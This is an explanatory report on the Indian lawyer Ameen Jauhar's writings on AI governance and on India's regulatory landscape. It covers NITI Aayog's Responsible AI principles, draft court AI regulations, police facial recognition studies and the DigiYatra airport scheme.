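# Ameen Jauhar's views on India's approach to regulating responsible AI

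## Who Ameen Jauhar is and how India makes rules for AI

Ameen Jauhar is an Indian lawyer and policy researcher who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). He led the technology law centre of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy (Vidhi), a Delhi think tank that researches and helps to draft legislation. He has written about police use of facial recognition, AI in the courts, and whether India should follow the European Union in passing one law for all AI. He has also contributed to work on responsible AI at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank.

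India has no general statute on AI. Its government has dealt with it through strategy papers, ministry notices, an older law on electronic communication and a newer one on personal data. Jauhar writes largely about what these leave out. To follow his writing, a reader needs to know which Indian bodies can make rules and which of their documents are binding.

### Career

Jauhar earned his law degree in 2012 at the West Bengal National University of Juridical Sciences. According to the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, he worked in the regulatory and policy team of the law firm J. Sagar Associates before he joined Vidhi, and he has practised in the Supreme Court of India, the Delhi High Court and various tribunals. He has a master's degree from University College London, where he studied how policymakers use research evidence.

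At Vidhi, he was a senior resident fellow and led the Centre for Applied Law and Technology Research (ALTR). Under him, the centre researched AI and data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on other people's behalf. He also worked on JALDI, Vidhi's judicial reform programme, in its dealings with two Supreme Court committees, one on AI and one on e-Courts, the programme for digitising Indian courts. In its profile of him, Vidhi describes this as "engagement" with the committees, which is less than membership, and doesn't say what he advised.

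Vidhi now describes all of this in the past tense but gives no leaving date. The best first-hand evidence of when he left is Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues' *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024), a study that Vidhi published in July 2024 with the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Its author notes say that Jauhar "was" a senior resident fellow, while his co-author Aditya Phalnikar "is" a research fellow, so the past tense looks deliberate and Jauhar had presumably left by then. Vidhi also lists an opinion piece of his from 4 January 2024 among its publications, which it probably would not have done if he had already left. This suggests that he left in the first half of 2024, though no dated announcement confirms it.

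He has since become Data Governance Lead at CABI, an international non-profit that works on agricultural and environmental knowledge. His profile page at the Centre for Responsible AI, *Ameen Jauhar*, also lists him as an Associate Research Fellow. The fellowship seems to be a secondary role, since the Centre's *Affiliates* page lists him among its outside fellows and gives CABI as his post.

Jauhar's recent signed work comes from his job at CABI. In *AI, copyright, and content licensing in digital agriculture*, a blog post for the International Food Policy Research Institute, he proposes a model licence, a standard contract that publishers and AI developers could adapt when a developer wants material to train an AI tool. His worked example is a developer building an advice tool for farmers in several Indian states. The post is undated but mentions a legal settlement from 2025. It does not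 discuss India's regulation of AI and gives little basis for inferring his views on that subject.

### The writings

Jauhar's views have to be pieced together from documents of unequal weight. A signed opinion is the best evidence of what he thinks. A co-written study shows what he was willing to put his name to alongside others, and a contribution to a government paper shows less than that, because the government settles the final text. The main items, apart from the court papers that he co-wrote for Vidhi and his contribution to NITI Aayog's work, are these:

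- **21 June 2021, journal article.** Jauhar's *Facing Up To the Risks of Automated Facial-Recognition Technologies* (2021) is a primer on police use of the technology, with a comparison of Indian, EU and US regulation.
- **August 2021, working paper.** Jauhar's *Indian Law Enforcement’s Ongoing Usage of Automated Facial Recognition Tech* (2021) has him as sole author. Vidhi published it as independent research that nobody had commissioned.
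- **26 January 2022, co-written research summary.** Jauhar and Vipra's *The increasing footprint of facial recognition technology in Indian law enforcement* (2022) appeared with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Jai Vipra was a colleague at ALTR.
- **11 February 2022, co-signed opinion.** Jauhar and Vipra's *Addressing Constitutional Challenges in Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) appeared in the legal news outlet JURIST.
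- **15 July 2022, signed opinion.** Jauhar's *Charting a separate course* (2022), in the legal news outlet Bar and Bench, is about why India should develop its own ideas on AI governance.
- **4 January 2024, signed opinion.** Jauhar (2024) wrote this one for the Financial Express, an Indian business newspaper.
- **July 2024, co-written study in two parts.** The first part is the study by Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues. The second, Parthasarathy, Ravindran and colleagues' *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024), has the subtitle *Case Studies*.
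- **2025 or later, signed blog post.** This is the piece on content licences for agriculture.

The facial recognition series includes at least one more working paper, on private companies' role in police systems. Jauhar co-wrote its summary, according to Biometric Update's *What is the private sector's role in facial recognition use*. His detailed legal work is therefore mostly about police use of facial recognition. There is much less material on his broader views about how India should regulate AI, and the piece in Bar and Bench is a five-minute read.

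That piece clearly gives his own views, since Bar and Bench printed it with a notice that they were the author's and did not reflect Vidhi's. This matters because Vidhi works closely with government. In the front matter of the study by Jauhar and colleagues, Vidhi says it has worked with more than 20 central ministries, the Supreme Court and 14 regulators and public institutions since 2013, and that the results include 77 enactments of binding law or policy.

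The 2024 study, by six authors, three of them from CeRAI, sets out a procedure for involving the people an AI system affects, who usually have little say in how anyone builds or uses it. It argues that involving them is fairer to them and will also make the system better, because they know things about their own circumstances that developers do not. It divides the life of an AI system into design, development and deployment, and works out who should take part at each stage and how to combine their contributions.

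The study draws on existing Indian statutes for precedents. Under the land acquisition act of 2013, a government that takes land for a private company's project with a public purpose needs the consent of 80 per cent of the affected families and must prepare a social impact assessment with them. The Forest Rights Act of 2006 gives the village assembly a part in deciding who holds rights in forest land. These are demanding precedents because both laws require participation. The second part of the study applies the participatory approach to police facial recognition and to language models in healthcare. Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that discussion of whether the task needs AI at all should come before any question about data quality, and they want an impact assessment before deployment.

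The record of Jauhar's writing is incomplete. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's notice of the Financial Express piece gives the newspaper, the date and Jauhar's name, but not the title or text. Vidhi's index of its AI publications also lists *AI for AI*, a blog piece of 23 February 2021 that calls for more Indian research on ethical and governance frameworks. The index names no author for the piece, so the index alone doesn't show whether Jauhar wrote it. No signed work of his on Indian AI regulation has been found from after July 2024, so this report cannot quote him on the government's later measures.

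### The institutions

NITI Aayog advises the central government and publishes strategies, but it cannot make law. It issued a national AI strategy in 2018 and seven non-binding Responsible AI principles in 2021. It later applied those principles to facial recognition in a discussion paper, though it had no power over the police forces using the technology. According to Parthasarathy and colleagues, that paper was still the only official Indian publication on facial recognition in July 2024.

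The power to regulate technology lies mainly with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which drafts bills in its field, makes rules under existing statutes and sends notices to companies. The fullest account of how it and its rivals see AI comes from Mohanty and Sahu's *India’s Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India. The authors drew on many discussions and on seventeen anonymous interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars. (Amlan Mohanty holds the same kind of fellowship at CeRAI as Jauhar does.)

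Mohanty and Sahu found that the Indian government was divided over regulating AI. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, which would replace the Information Technology Act 2000 and regulate high-risk AI systems. In March 2024 the government suddenly told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models. One official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that another agency was behind this order, since MeitY preferred light regulation. Another official, who helped frame AI policy, thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks.

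Several other offices have a say. The Principal Scientific Adviser, who counsels the prime minister and cabinet on science, was responsible for consulting the ministries and giving strategic guidance on AI regulation. By November 2024, a subcommittee convened by MeitY and reporting to the Adviser had an unpublished draft on the subject. Mohanty and Sahu also expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to have a lot of influence, because their authority extends across ministries.

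Sector regulators have narrower but firmer powers. The Reserve Bank of India can give banks binding directions, and it could issue one on automated lending even if Parliament never passed a law on AI. By 2024, the Reserve Bank and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India had both begun to set out the risks they saw in AI. State governments also matter, especially for facial recognition, because the constitution puts the police under the states. When a challenge to police facial recognition reached the courts in Telangana, Jauhar and Vipra saw it as a chance for the state government to consider its own legislation.

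When somebody sues, courts can test the state's actions against the constitution, which has included a fundamental right to privacy since the Supreme Court's 2017 Puttaswamy judgment. India has no dedicated law on facial recognition, and The News Minute's *Explained* describes a public interest petition in the Delhi High Court over police surveillance of protesters. A judge in such a case can forbid a practice or order safeguards. But litigation is slow and depends on what the parties bring before the court, and a judgment on one police force's cameras will not establish how a hospital should test a diagnostic system. The Supreme Court also has its own stake in the subject, as the work of its AI committee shows.

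### From strategy to statute

India's official documents on AI differ a good deal in legal force, and press reports often blur the differences. A strategy is not legally binding. It can guide public spending and establish terms for later rules, but a citizen harmed by an algorithm cannot sue under NITI Aayog's principles.

An advisory is a ministry's notice telling companies how to comply with the law. Its own legal force is disputed. If it restates a duty already in a statute, the obligation comes from the statute. If it adds a duty, such as asking for permission before releasing a model, the ministry needs to point to a legal power to do so. The March 2024 advisory demanded immediate compliance, but the government withdrew and replaced it after sharp criticism. Companies have reason to take such a notice seriously even when they doubt its legality, because the ministry that sends it also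 regulates them.

Statutory rules are binding. A ministry makes them under a power that Parliament has granted in an Act, and a court may strike down rules that exceed that power. MeitY's rules for intermediaries, which are services that store or pass on other people's content, are statutory rules made under the Information Technology Act. Such rules appeal to a ministry because it can amend them quickly, without waiting for a new bill to pass.

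An Act of Parliament ranks above all of these and can do what rules cannot, such as set up a new regulator or create new rights. It needs a majority in both houses and the president's assent. Even then it may have no effect for years, because many Indian statutes come into force only when the government issues a notification. Jauhar and colleagues give an example from labour law. The president had assented to four new labour codes, dating from 2019 and 2020, but in 2024 the old laws still applied because the government had not fully brought the new ones into force. According to Mohanty and Sahu, MeitY was considering an amendment to the Information Technology Act because that would take less time than a new Digital India Act.

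### The regulatory options

People who argue about AI regulation in India often treat two separate questions as one. The first is how much should be compulsory. Light-touch regulation relies on existing law, guidelines and voluntary measures, and adds few new legal duties; NITI Aayog's principles are an example. Binding regulation imposes duties, through a statute or statutory rules, that a regulator or court can enforce. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) is binding, although Parliament did not write it specifically for AI. The subheading of The Tribune's *Can Indian laws tame AI before it governs us?*, which says India's regulation touches AI "at its edges", is therefore more accurate than the article's headline complaint about the absence of binding AI regulation. Taken literally, complaints like that are too sweeping.

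The other question is how much one law should cover. An omnibus law, such as the EU's AI Act, governs AI across all sectors. The Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. Sector-specific rules deal with one field or one use. Jauhar drew this contrast in 2022, when the EU law was still a proposal. His examples of the narrower approach were American efforts aimed at hiring algorithms and Chinese rules for recommendation algorithms.

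How broad an AI law is doesn't determine how strict it is. A government could pass an omnibus law with hardly any duties in it, or a law that covers only police cameras but makes misuse by officers punishable by prison. Opposing an Indian AI Act on the European model therefore doesn't mean favouring light regulation, though companies that dislike both broad laws and strict ones may be happy for people to confuse the two positions.

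In their interviews, Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for the time being, but not on which binding rules it did need, or when. Some lawyers saw an unnecessary rush to draft legislation and wanted officials to apply existing laws, while others thought the unintended effects of AI called for a separate statute. One activist wanted immediate intervention in the government's own use of AI, including facial recognition in public services, because people's legal rights were most at risk there. The interviewees are anonymous, so none of these opinions can be attributed to Jauhar, and his views have to be drawn from work that carries his name.

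## NITI Aayog's national strategy and its Responsible AI principles

In his broadest writing on AI regulation, Jauhar examines whose ideas ethical principles reflect, what their words mean in India and who enforces them. NITI Aayog published India's main official statement of such principles in a two-part "approach document" in 2021, building on its 2018 national strategy.

### The 2018 strategy

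NITI Aayog's June 2018 *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* is mostly a plan for getting India to use more AI. Its slogan, #AIforAll, refers to social benefits the market won't deliver by itself. The strategy picks five sectors where the government would have to take the lead: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. It also presents India as an "AI garage", where developers would build products that suit other developing countries and so serve 40 per cent of the world.

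One chapter towards the end covers ethics, privacy and security. It recommends a data protection law, sector-specific rules, self-regulation and regular comparison of Indian privacy law with international standards such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Its most specific ideas concern liability and favour developers. Someone harmed by AI software would have to show negligence, whereas under strict liability the developer would pay regardless of fault. Developers who had taken appropriate care in design and testing would get a safe harbour, which limits what they owe. Each company would pay only for its own share of the harm, and nobody could sue over harm they only feared. A patient or a farmer would struggle to win a case on these terms. NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India* (2021) later described how hard it is to trace an error to any one party when a system is opaque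 and many parties were involved in it.

The chapter relies on foreign models. It uses the usual ethics framework of fairness, accountability and transparency. It suggests following Britain, which was setting up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and using OpenAI's charter as a model for the ethics councils it proposes at Indian research centres.

### The seven principles

NITI Aayog released a draft of its principles in July 2020. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, called the draft a "significant statement of intent" but said India still needed a constitutionally sound framework that people could act on. The final version followed in February 2021.

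It covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and it draws on real cases. In one, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the blame could have fallen on the safety driver, the company or the technology. In another, a recruitment tool that Amazon tested rated men above women because it had learned from ten years of mostly male applications. NITI Aayog identified general problems from such cases, matched them to rights in the Indian Constitution and arrived at seven principles. The table roughly matches these to the five principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published in May 2019, as CeRAI lists them.

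| NITI Aayog's principle | What it asks for | Nearest OECD principle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Systems that work as intended throughout their life, with redress and compensation for harm | Robustness, security and safety |
| Equality | Equal treatment of people in the same relevant circumstances | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | No loss of opportunity because of identity, no deepening of historic divisions such as caste, and affordable redress | Human-centred values and fairness; inclusive growth |
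| Privacy and security | Protection of the data used in training | Partly robustness, security and safety |
| Transparency | Records of design and functioning, open to outside audit as far as possible | Transparency and explainability |
| Accountability | Responsibility for everyone involved, with impact assessments and audits | Accountability |
| Positive human values | Promotion of such values, without disturbing social harmony | Human-centred values and fairness |

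The headings are therefore mostly familiar, but some of the details are specific to India. NITI Aayog names caste and descent among the divisions that AI must not deepen. It also bases the list on "constitutional morality", a Supreme Court doctrine that the Constitution's values prevail over the majority's social morality when the two conflict. The seventh principle, which protects "social harmony", fits badly with this doctrine. A service that helps an inter-caste couple find a home may well disturb social harmony in their street, yet constitutional morality is meant to protect such couples.

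The acknowledgements thank Vidhi, Google, the World Economic Forum (as "Knowledge partner") and Microsoft (for arranging legal input). They do not mention Jauhar, and nothing links him to a particular principle.

### Putting the principles into practice

The second part, *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), came out in August 2021 and proposes regulating according to risk. The government should consider closer scrutiny and compulsory safeguards for systems that could violate fundamental rights or are very likely to do harm. Companies would regulate low-risk systems themselves, with some way for people to complain. If a system's risk is unknown, officials would monitor it in a sandbox, a controlled trial.

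Sector regulators would stay in charge of AI in their own fields. In 2019, the securities regulator had already required stockbrokers and mutual funds to report the AI they used. Legislation might come later for regulated or high-risk uses. One example in the paper is evidence law, which did not clearly cover the output of predictive policing algorithms.

For companies, Satish and Syal suggest internal ethics boards, self-assessment guides and outside audits. In response to concerns about cost, they point to start-ups that make one senior person responsible for responsible AI and rely on free tools and courses. They also want the government to require responsible practices in the AI it buys and to specify in the procurement documents who is liable for a breach. The procurement proposal may be the most practical idea in the paper, since it needs no new statute. However, a contract normally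 gives rights to the government that signed it, so a person wrongly refused a benefit would still need another way to seek redress.

A new Council for Ethics and Technology would coordinate all this. It would be an independent body of computer scientists, lawyers, security experts, and representatives of industry and civil society. It would help identify high-risk uses, write model guidelines and help ministries draft laws, but it could not issue orders. Two years later, JICIL's *Nurturing AI's Potential* (2023) still recommended the council as a good source of "soft" regulation, but the government does not appear to have set it up.

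### The charge that India's ethics are derivative

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *AI for AI* dates from the same month as the seven principles. It is credited to Jauhar and Abhishek Gupta, though the text on Vidhi's site has no byline. The paper doesn't mention the principles, and the NITI Aayog document it cites is the 2018 strategy.

The article starts from the prime minister's call in May 2020 for a self-reliant India. It argues that a country cannot be self-reliant unless its policies reflect its own circumstances, and that India's work on AI ethics has been "largely derivative". Ideas from western Europe and North America now pass for global standards. The article acknowledges that decades of scholarship support these ideas, but argues that they carry western values and would need "considerable rework" to function in India. Indians already agree that AI should be fair, accountable,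 transparent and inclusive, but nobody has yet defined what those words mean for more than a billion people who differ in language, culture, income and access to technology. The article calls on national and state governments to support empirical research to define them, with the people affected taking part.

The charge is fair as a description, and the second part of NITI Aayog's document supports it even more strongly than the first. The central rule of its risk-based approach is that requirements should be stricter where the potential for harm is greater. This repeats, almost word for word, a recommendation of the German Data Ethics Commission that appears in an appendix. The examples given with the proposal for a council are British and Singaporean. Satish and Syal themselves say that western concerns and philosophies dominate thinking on AI ethics, and they expect an Indian perspective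 to develop as adoption matures.

But a borrowed idea may still be a good one. The article gives no example of a western definition leading to the wrong answer in India, and it would need one to show that borrowing does harm.

### What an Indian definition of equality would have to settle

The principle of equality could supply the missing case. It requires AI systems to treat people equally if their circumstances "relevant to the decision" are the same. The Constitution forbids caste discrimination but lets the government make special provision, including in college admissions, for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which are officially listed disadvantaged groups, and for other "backward classes". An admissions system that ignored caste would treat every applicant identically but could not fill the places reserved for these groups, while a lender's system that marked people down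 for their caste would be plainly discriminatory. An Indian definition would therefore have to specify when caste is relevant and whether it should count for or against a person.

It would also have to specify how to measure unequal treatment. The self-assessment guide in NITI Aayog's first part tells developers to calculate error rates for different groups and compare them with the project's fairness goals, which an ethics committee may set. It does not specify which groups to compare or how big a gap is too big. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to screen 2,000 eligible families, half of them from the Scheduled Castes. The model wrongly rejects 100 of the Scheduled Caste families and 20 of the others. It is right in 94 per cent of cases, but the Scheduled Caste families are five times as likely to be wrongly denied the benefit. Two committees could disagree about whether that result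 is acceptable, and both could say they had followed the guide.

The data needed to test whether a model is fair is also hard to get. A developer who wants to compare error rates by caste has to know people's caste, and collecting that information creates a privacy risk. According to Satish and Syal, there are few reliable proxies that could be used instead. The digital divide makes it hard to get data that covers everybody, and the government publishes its own large datasets only as summary statistics. Local research would clearly help with these problems, and an imported definition would leave many of them unsolved.

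A definition should also cover what happens to people while a machine's decision is in doubt. When its fraud detection system flags a claim, India's public health insurance scheme sensibly holds back only the payment to the hospital during the investigation, and the patient still gets treatment without delay.

The nation may not be the right level for setting such definitions. The article warns against leaving policy on Nagaland, a state in the far north-east, to officials in New Delhi, who lack experience of life in the state. By the same reasoning, a definition from New Delhi could suit Nagaland about as badly as one from Brussels.

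The authors also want India to stay aligned with its major trading partners so that they can keep exchanging ideas and technology. NITI Aayog, too, wanted principles based on the nation's values and compatible with international standards. These two aims are easy enough to combine in methods of testing and documentation. A developer could follow one procedure in Delhi and Paris and add caste to the groups it checks in India. Satish and Syal similarly propose choosing standards primarily on Indian social, economic, political and cultural grounds, and using international ones where the goals are common.

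The aims conflict when a trading partner's law requires something the Indian definition excludes, and the article doesn't specify which aim should take priority. Commercial pressure would probably favour the trading partner's law. India exported $128.6 billion of software services in 2019–20, and companies that depend on a foreign market tend to design their products for its rules first.

### The 2022 column

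In July 2022 Jauhar returned to the subject under his own name, beginning with nuclear technology. Other countries treated India as a pariah in the 1970s, and treaties have often hindered its domestic interests. The debates over AI reminded him of this history, but he thought India was now too large and too confident to accept the same role again.

He also complained, as the 2021 article had not, that there were more than 160 ethical frameworks for AI but no real regulation or enforcement. He partly attributed this observation to others in the field, but he called the gap a "lacuna" himself and discussed what "future legislation" should contain, warning against sweeping exemptions for the state. This is good evidence that he did not think voluntary principles were enough. NITI Aayog's seven principles are open to the same objection, though he did not mention them.

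He was much less clear about what kind of law he wanted. He contrasted the EU's omnibus proposal with narrower American efforts, which also covered criminal justice and predictive policing, and with Chinese rules, which he attributed to the state's concern for its own dominance. He argued that India should develop its own ideas of fairness, transparency, accountability and trustworthiness, and so give Asia and the Global South an alternative to "continental and American constructs". He did not say whether that alternative should be one broad law or several targeted ones, so the column does not take a position for or against an Indian AI Act.

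Also in the column, Jauhar called India the largest AI market, ahead of China and the US, without giving a source or saying what he was measuring. On any measure of spending, this was almost certainly wrong. Less than a year earlier, Satish and Syal had described India's adoption of AI as "nascent". Jauhar may have been thinking of potential users, which would be easier to defend. He also expected the EU to pass its AI Act before the end of 2022, but it took until 2024. The year appears in the Act's official number, Regulation 2024/1689, which Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues cite in *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*.

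The forecast hardly matters to his argument. The market claim, which he used to explain why the world would listen to India, matters more, but India's population and its similarity to other developing countries would have explained this equally well. He was right that India would get a platform. In February 2026 New Delhi hosted the first global AI summit held in the Global South. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the discussion centred on AI's real-world impact, whereas the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, had been about existential risks. Enforcement has lagged behind. *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026) finds that Indian policy spells out the state's discretion more fully than the safeguards against it.

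### The case for borrowing

There is a good case for adopting international standards instead. AI systems cross borders, and a developer that must satisfy a different idea of fairness in every country will either spend heavily on compliance or avoid the smaller markets. An opinion piece in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, goes further and calls the race for regulatory leadership "counter-intuitive". It argues that regulation works only if countries cooperate, so moving first brings no legitimate advantage.

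International standards are not always western, either. All 193 member states of UNESCO, including India, committed to its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which ThePrint reports came out of a global process. ThePrint adds that successful implementation is far from certain, including in India.

Jauhar's complaint about enforcement supports the case for borrowing a framework. If 160 frameworks have achieved little because nobody enforces them, another one in Indian terms will not achieve more by itself, and India could start enforcing a borrowed one sooner. He could reply that no regulator can enforce "fairness" until somebody decides what counts as a breach, and the welfare office example supports him. But that justifies writing some definitions and thresholds into Indian rules, which is a much smaller job than building an Indian school of thought on AI.

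Indian commentators still disagree about this. Kumar (2024), in *Regulation.ai@India*, says that the EU has taken the lead with its AI Act, as it did on data protection, where India took nearly five years longer to get a law. He writes that India must not delay its own comprehensive AI regulation. Matthan (2025), in *AI regulation report*, argues that a MeitY report of January 2025 relies too heavily on principles from the Global North, and that its reasoning will hold back the Indian AI industry. Jauhar started from much the same premise but worried about enforcement rather than industry. An Indian approach could therefore mean either weaker or stronger rules.

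Dadhich and colleagues, from an Indian law school and a Swiss consultancy, commented on the same MeitY report. They ask India to pioneer principles for the Global South, whose countries may need AI more urgently and so weigh its risks differently. They also recommend that India sort AI applications into tiers of risk, using the EU's AI Act as a model.

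## Rules for particular uses: courts and facial recognition

Most of Jauhar's detailed work concerns the courts and the police, where a wrong output from an AI system can lead to someone losing their liberty. General principles are of limited use to a court clerk or police officer deciding whether to rely on such an output. These officials need to know which uses the rules allow, who must check the result and what happens to the data.

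### AI in the courts

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy published the strategy paper *Responsible AI for the Indian Justice System* in 2021. The Supreme Court already had a translation tool, SUVAAS, and a newer tool for court administration, SUPACE. Vidhi's summary of the paper lists no authors, so the paper's recommendations are weak evidence of Jauhar's personal views.

The paper's roadmap has three stages. The courts would begin by adopting an ethical charter, consulting the legal profession, and planning research and training. They would then expand the Supreme Court's AI committee, publish open datasets and draw on private developers. Finally, they would deploy AI in phases. The first tools would handle administration, such as scheduling hearings, and the lessons from them would inform later tools that support decisions. The paper suggests that software could speed up cases involving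 traffic fines and compensation for road accidents. It also warns that the law could stagnate in the long run if courts came to depend on AI. The draft charter published with it was meant as a "conversation starter" towards a full legal and ethical framework.

The Supreme Court of India has now drafted such a framework, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). It would apply to every court and tribunal in the country, each from a date chosen by the relevant chief justice. The Court's AI Committee, headed by Justice P.S. Narasimha, prepared the text, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*.

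The draft would flatly prohibit courts from using AI to score a person's flight risk, likelihood of reoffending, eligibility for bail or credibility as a witness, and judges from reaching a decision through an algorithm alone. Before approving any system, the responsible body would need an impact assessment covering the training data, the risk of bias and the procedure for remedying harm. A committee of judges could suspend a system that broke one of the prohibitions.

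Like Vidhi's roadmap, the draft treats administration as the safer place for AI, and it offers faster approval for administrative tools that don't use the parties' personal data. But it favours adoption more strongly. It would require courts to presume in favour of responsible AI and record their reasons for refusing a tool, whereas Vidhi wanted experience with simple tools before anything more ambitious. Although the draft warns about fabricated precedents, it has a surprising loophole that lets the officer responsible for an AI output skip verifying it if they record why.

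The Court took comments on the draft until 15 July 2026. No comment on it by Jauhar has been found, and there is no evidence that Vidhi's paper influenced it.

### The study of police facial recognition

Jauhar and Vipra's January 2022 research summary covers three Vidhi working papers on how state police forces use facial recognition. The software can be used for verification or identification. Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a face with one stored image to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a face with a whole database. Police surveillance mostly relies on identification, and the people on camera usually don't know it is happening.

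The first working paper, which Jauhar wrote alone, sets out the legal and technical risks. For this paper, Vidhi asked several states for information about their systems. Most replied that they had no formal bidding process and no official records of the activity, and none supplied a police manual or regulation governing it. Without legal limits, officers can choose whom to target. Police in Delhi had reportedly obtained software to find missing children and then used it on protesters.

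The paper also doubts that the technology would help to convict anybody, because the Indian Evidence Act 1872, then in force, did not provide for it. This is a good argument against spending money on these systems, but it does little to protect suspects. Police can use a match as a lead, or question or detain someone because of it, without ever having to show it to a court.

The main technical problem is that developers have few Indian datasets to train on. Faces also vary so much between regions that Jauhar and Vipra expect any attempt at a national system to become a "serious logistical nightmare". The NITI Aayog paper to which both later contributed, however, calls access to a pan-Indian database of faces "essential" for a robust system. Such a database might well reduce errors, but it would also be a very powerful tool for surveillance.

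The second working paper maps the areas that Delhi's police stations cover against the population of each ward, and treats areas with few residents per station as relatively over-policed. Excluding areas with a low civilian population, nearly half of the most heavily policed fifth of areas had a Muslim share of the population above the city's average of 12.86 per cent. The paper argues that more policing means more facial recognition, and so more errors in absolute numbers, and that existing bias among the police would make these errors more harmful to Muslims.

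This is suggestive, but the number of residents per station is a crude measure. It does not show how many officers work there or where the cameras are, and the police data on cameras was too poor to make up for this. The summary also omits the share of other areas that exceed the 12.86 per cent threshold, so a reader cannot judge how unusual "nearly half" is. Jauhar and Vipra acknowledge that the data did not prove deliberate over-policing of Muslim areas.

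The third paper is about procurement. The public could not find out who had bid, what the contracts required, how accurate the systems were or which officers could use them. Companies backed by venture capital sometimes discounted their products to get police forces to adopt them, which lets a sales strategy influence surveillance policy. It was also unclear whether companies only supplied the software or also helped run it. If they helped run it, the state would be delegating surveillance to them.

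The summary's one firm recommendation is that Delhi's police should stop using facial recognition until the public and its representatives have examined the questions of equality and over-policing. It comes from the Delhi paper, which NITI Aayog and other later sources credit to Vipra alone. Jauhar signed a summary that says "we recommended" the halt, so he was evidently willing to be associated with it. That is not enough to call it his own proposal or to extend it to the rest of India.

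### DigiYatra as a test of the principles

In November 2022, NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All*, a draft for public comment, applied the seven Responsible AI principles to a real system for the first time. Vidhi was its "Knowledge Partner". The acknowledgements list Jauhar, Vipra, Dhruv Somayajula and Trishee Goyal of Vidhi, along with NITI Aayog staff and several ministries, including the Ministry of Home Affairs. They don't specify who contributed what, so none of the recommendations can be attributed to Jauhar in particular.

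The system was DigiYatra, a Ministry of Civil Aviation scheme that lets air passengers use their faces in place of paper documents. A non-profit company, the Digi Yatra Foundation, runs it. NITI Aayog was examining a project it had worked on. The foundation had approached it in 2021 for help finding a start-up to build the system, and a NITI Aayog committee then oversaw the technical requirements. The paper assesses the ministry's policy of March 2021.

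To enrol, the passenger signs up through an app, which creates an encrypted identity wallet on their phone. The foundation planned to check identities against Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and a security officer would carry out the first check at the airport. The policy let the "head of the family" consent for a spouse or dependent parents. NITI Aayog objected that these are adults who can decide for themselves, and wanted explicit consent from each of them before the system created their credentials. It also wanted clear notices in English and at least one local language.

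**Matching.** At later checkpoints, the software verifies the passenger's face so that staff don't have to inspect documents. The policy required face images to meet an international quality standard, but NITI Aayog also wanted an agency to publish standards for bias and errors. It had tested start-ups' algorithms on 11,157 images of 1,000 people, many of them disguised. This is a reasonable way to check whether a beard or sunglasses will cause errors, but a poor test of fairness between groups, since a community that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have about ten people in a representative sample of that size. NITI Aayog also recommended keeping manual checks permanently, so that a failed match or the lack of a smartphone would not stop anyone from flying.

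**Consent to other uses.** Passengers could agree to share their data with cab operators and other businesses. The paper says sharing should be off unless the passenger turns it on, and passengers should be able to change their minds at any time. Businesses would have to sign licensing and data security agreements before receiving sensitive data.

The airport would delete a passenger's facial data 24 hours after departure. But the policy let the system's operators change this setting "based on security requirements", and did not make clear when they would delete other information or copies of the facial data held elsewhere. NITI Aayog asked for a time limit on keeping each type of data and for written security exceptions, which a proposed ethics committee would define and review.

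The policy also allowed the operators to give passenger data to any security or government agency under the protocols in force at the time. NITI Aayog replied that such sharing must pass the test in the Puttaswamy privacy judgment, which requires a valid law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. It also suggested that the ethics committee draft the protocols. This is the weakest of the safeguards, because an ethics committee that a deploying agency sets up may find it hard to refuse a request from the police or the intelligence services.

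The policy only provided a way to complain about airlines and travel agents. NITI Aayog proposed a proper complaints procedure with a right of appeal, and recommended an ombudsman for facial recognition systems in general.

These proposals are much more useful than the seven principles alone. "Equality", for example, becomes a rule that a husband can't enrol his wife. But DigiYatra was an easy case, because its passengers choose to enrol, can refuse without missing their flight, and get shorter queues in return. None of this is true of somebody who walks past a police camera, and the paper acknowledges that security uses do not rely on consent.

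Identification also produces far more errors. Suppose software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. At an airport gate, it would accept one impostor in 100,000. If police compared 50,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people, the same software would make 50 million comparisons and produce about 500 false matches.

NITI Aayog did make recommendations for other systems, including those the police use. It said government agencies should publish error rates for different demographic groups, explain why a task needs AI before they invite bids, and let independent bodies monitor the results. These proposals address many of the faults that Vidhi's procurement study found. NITI Aayog's paper also called for a data protection law that would bind law enforcement agencies.

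### The 2024 version

The later version, Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for All*, appeared in April 2024 as a "research paper". NITI Aayog paid for it, but a disclaimer places all responsibility for the findings and opinions on Vidhi. The front matter credits no individuals, so it is even weaker evidence of Jauhar's views than the 2022 paper, which at least names him.

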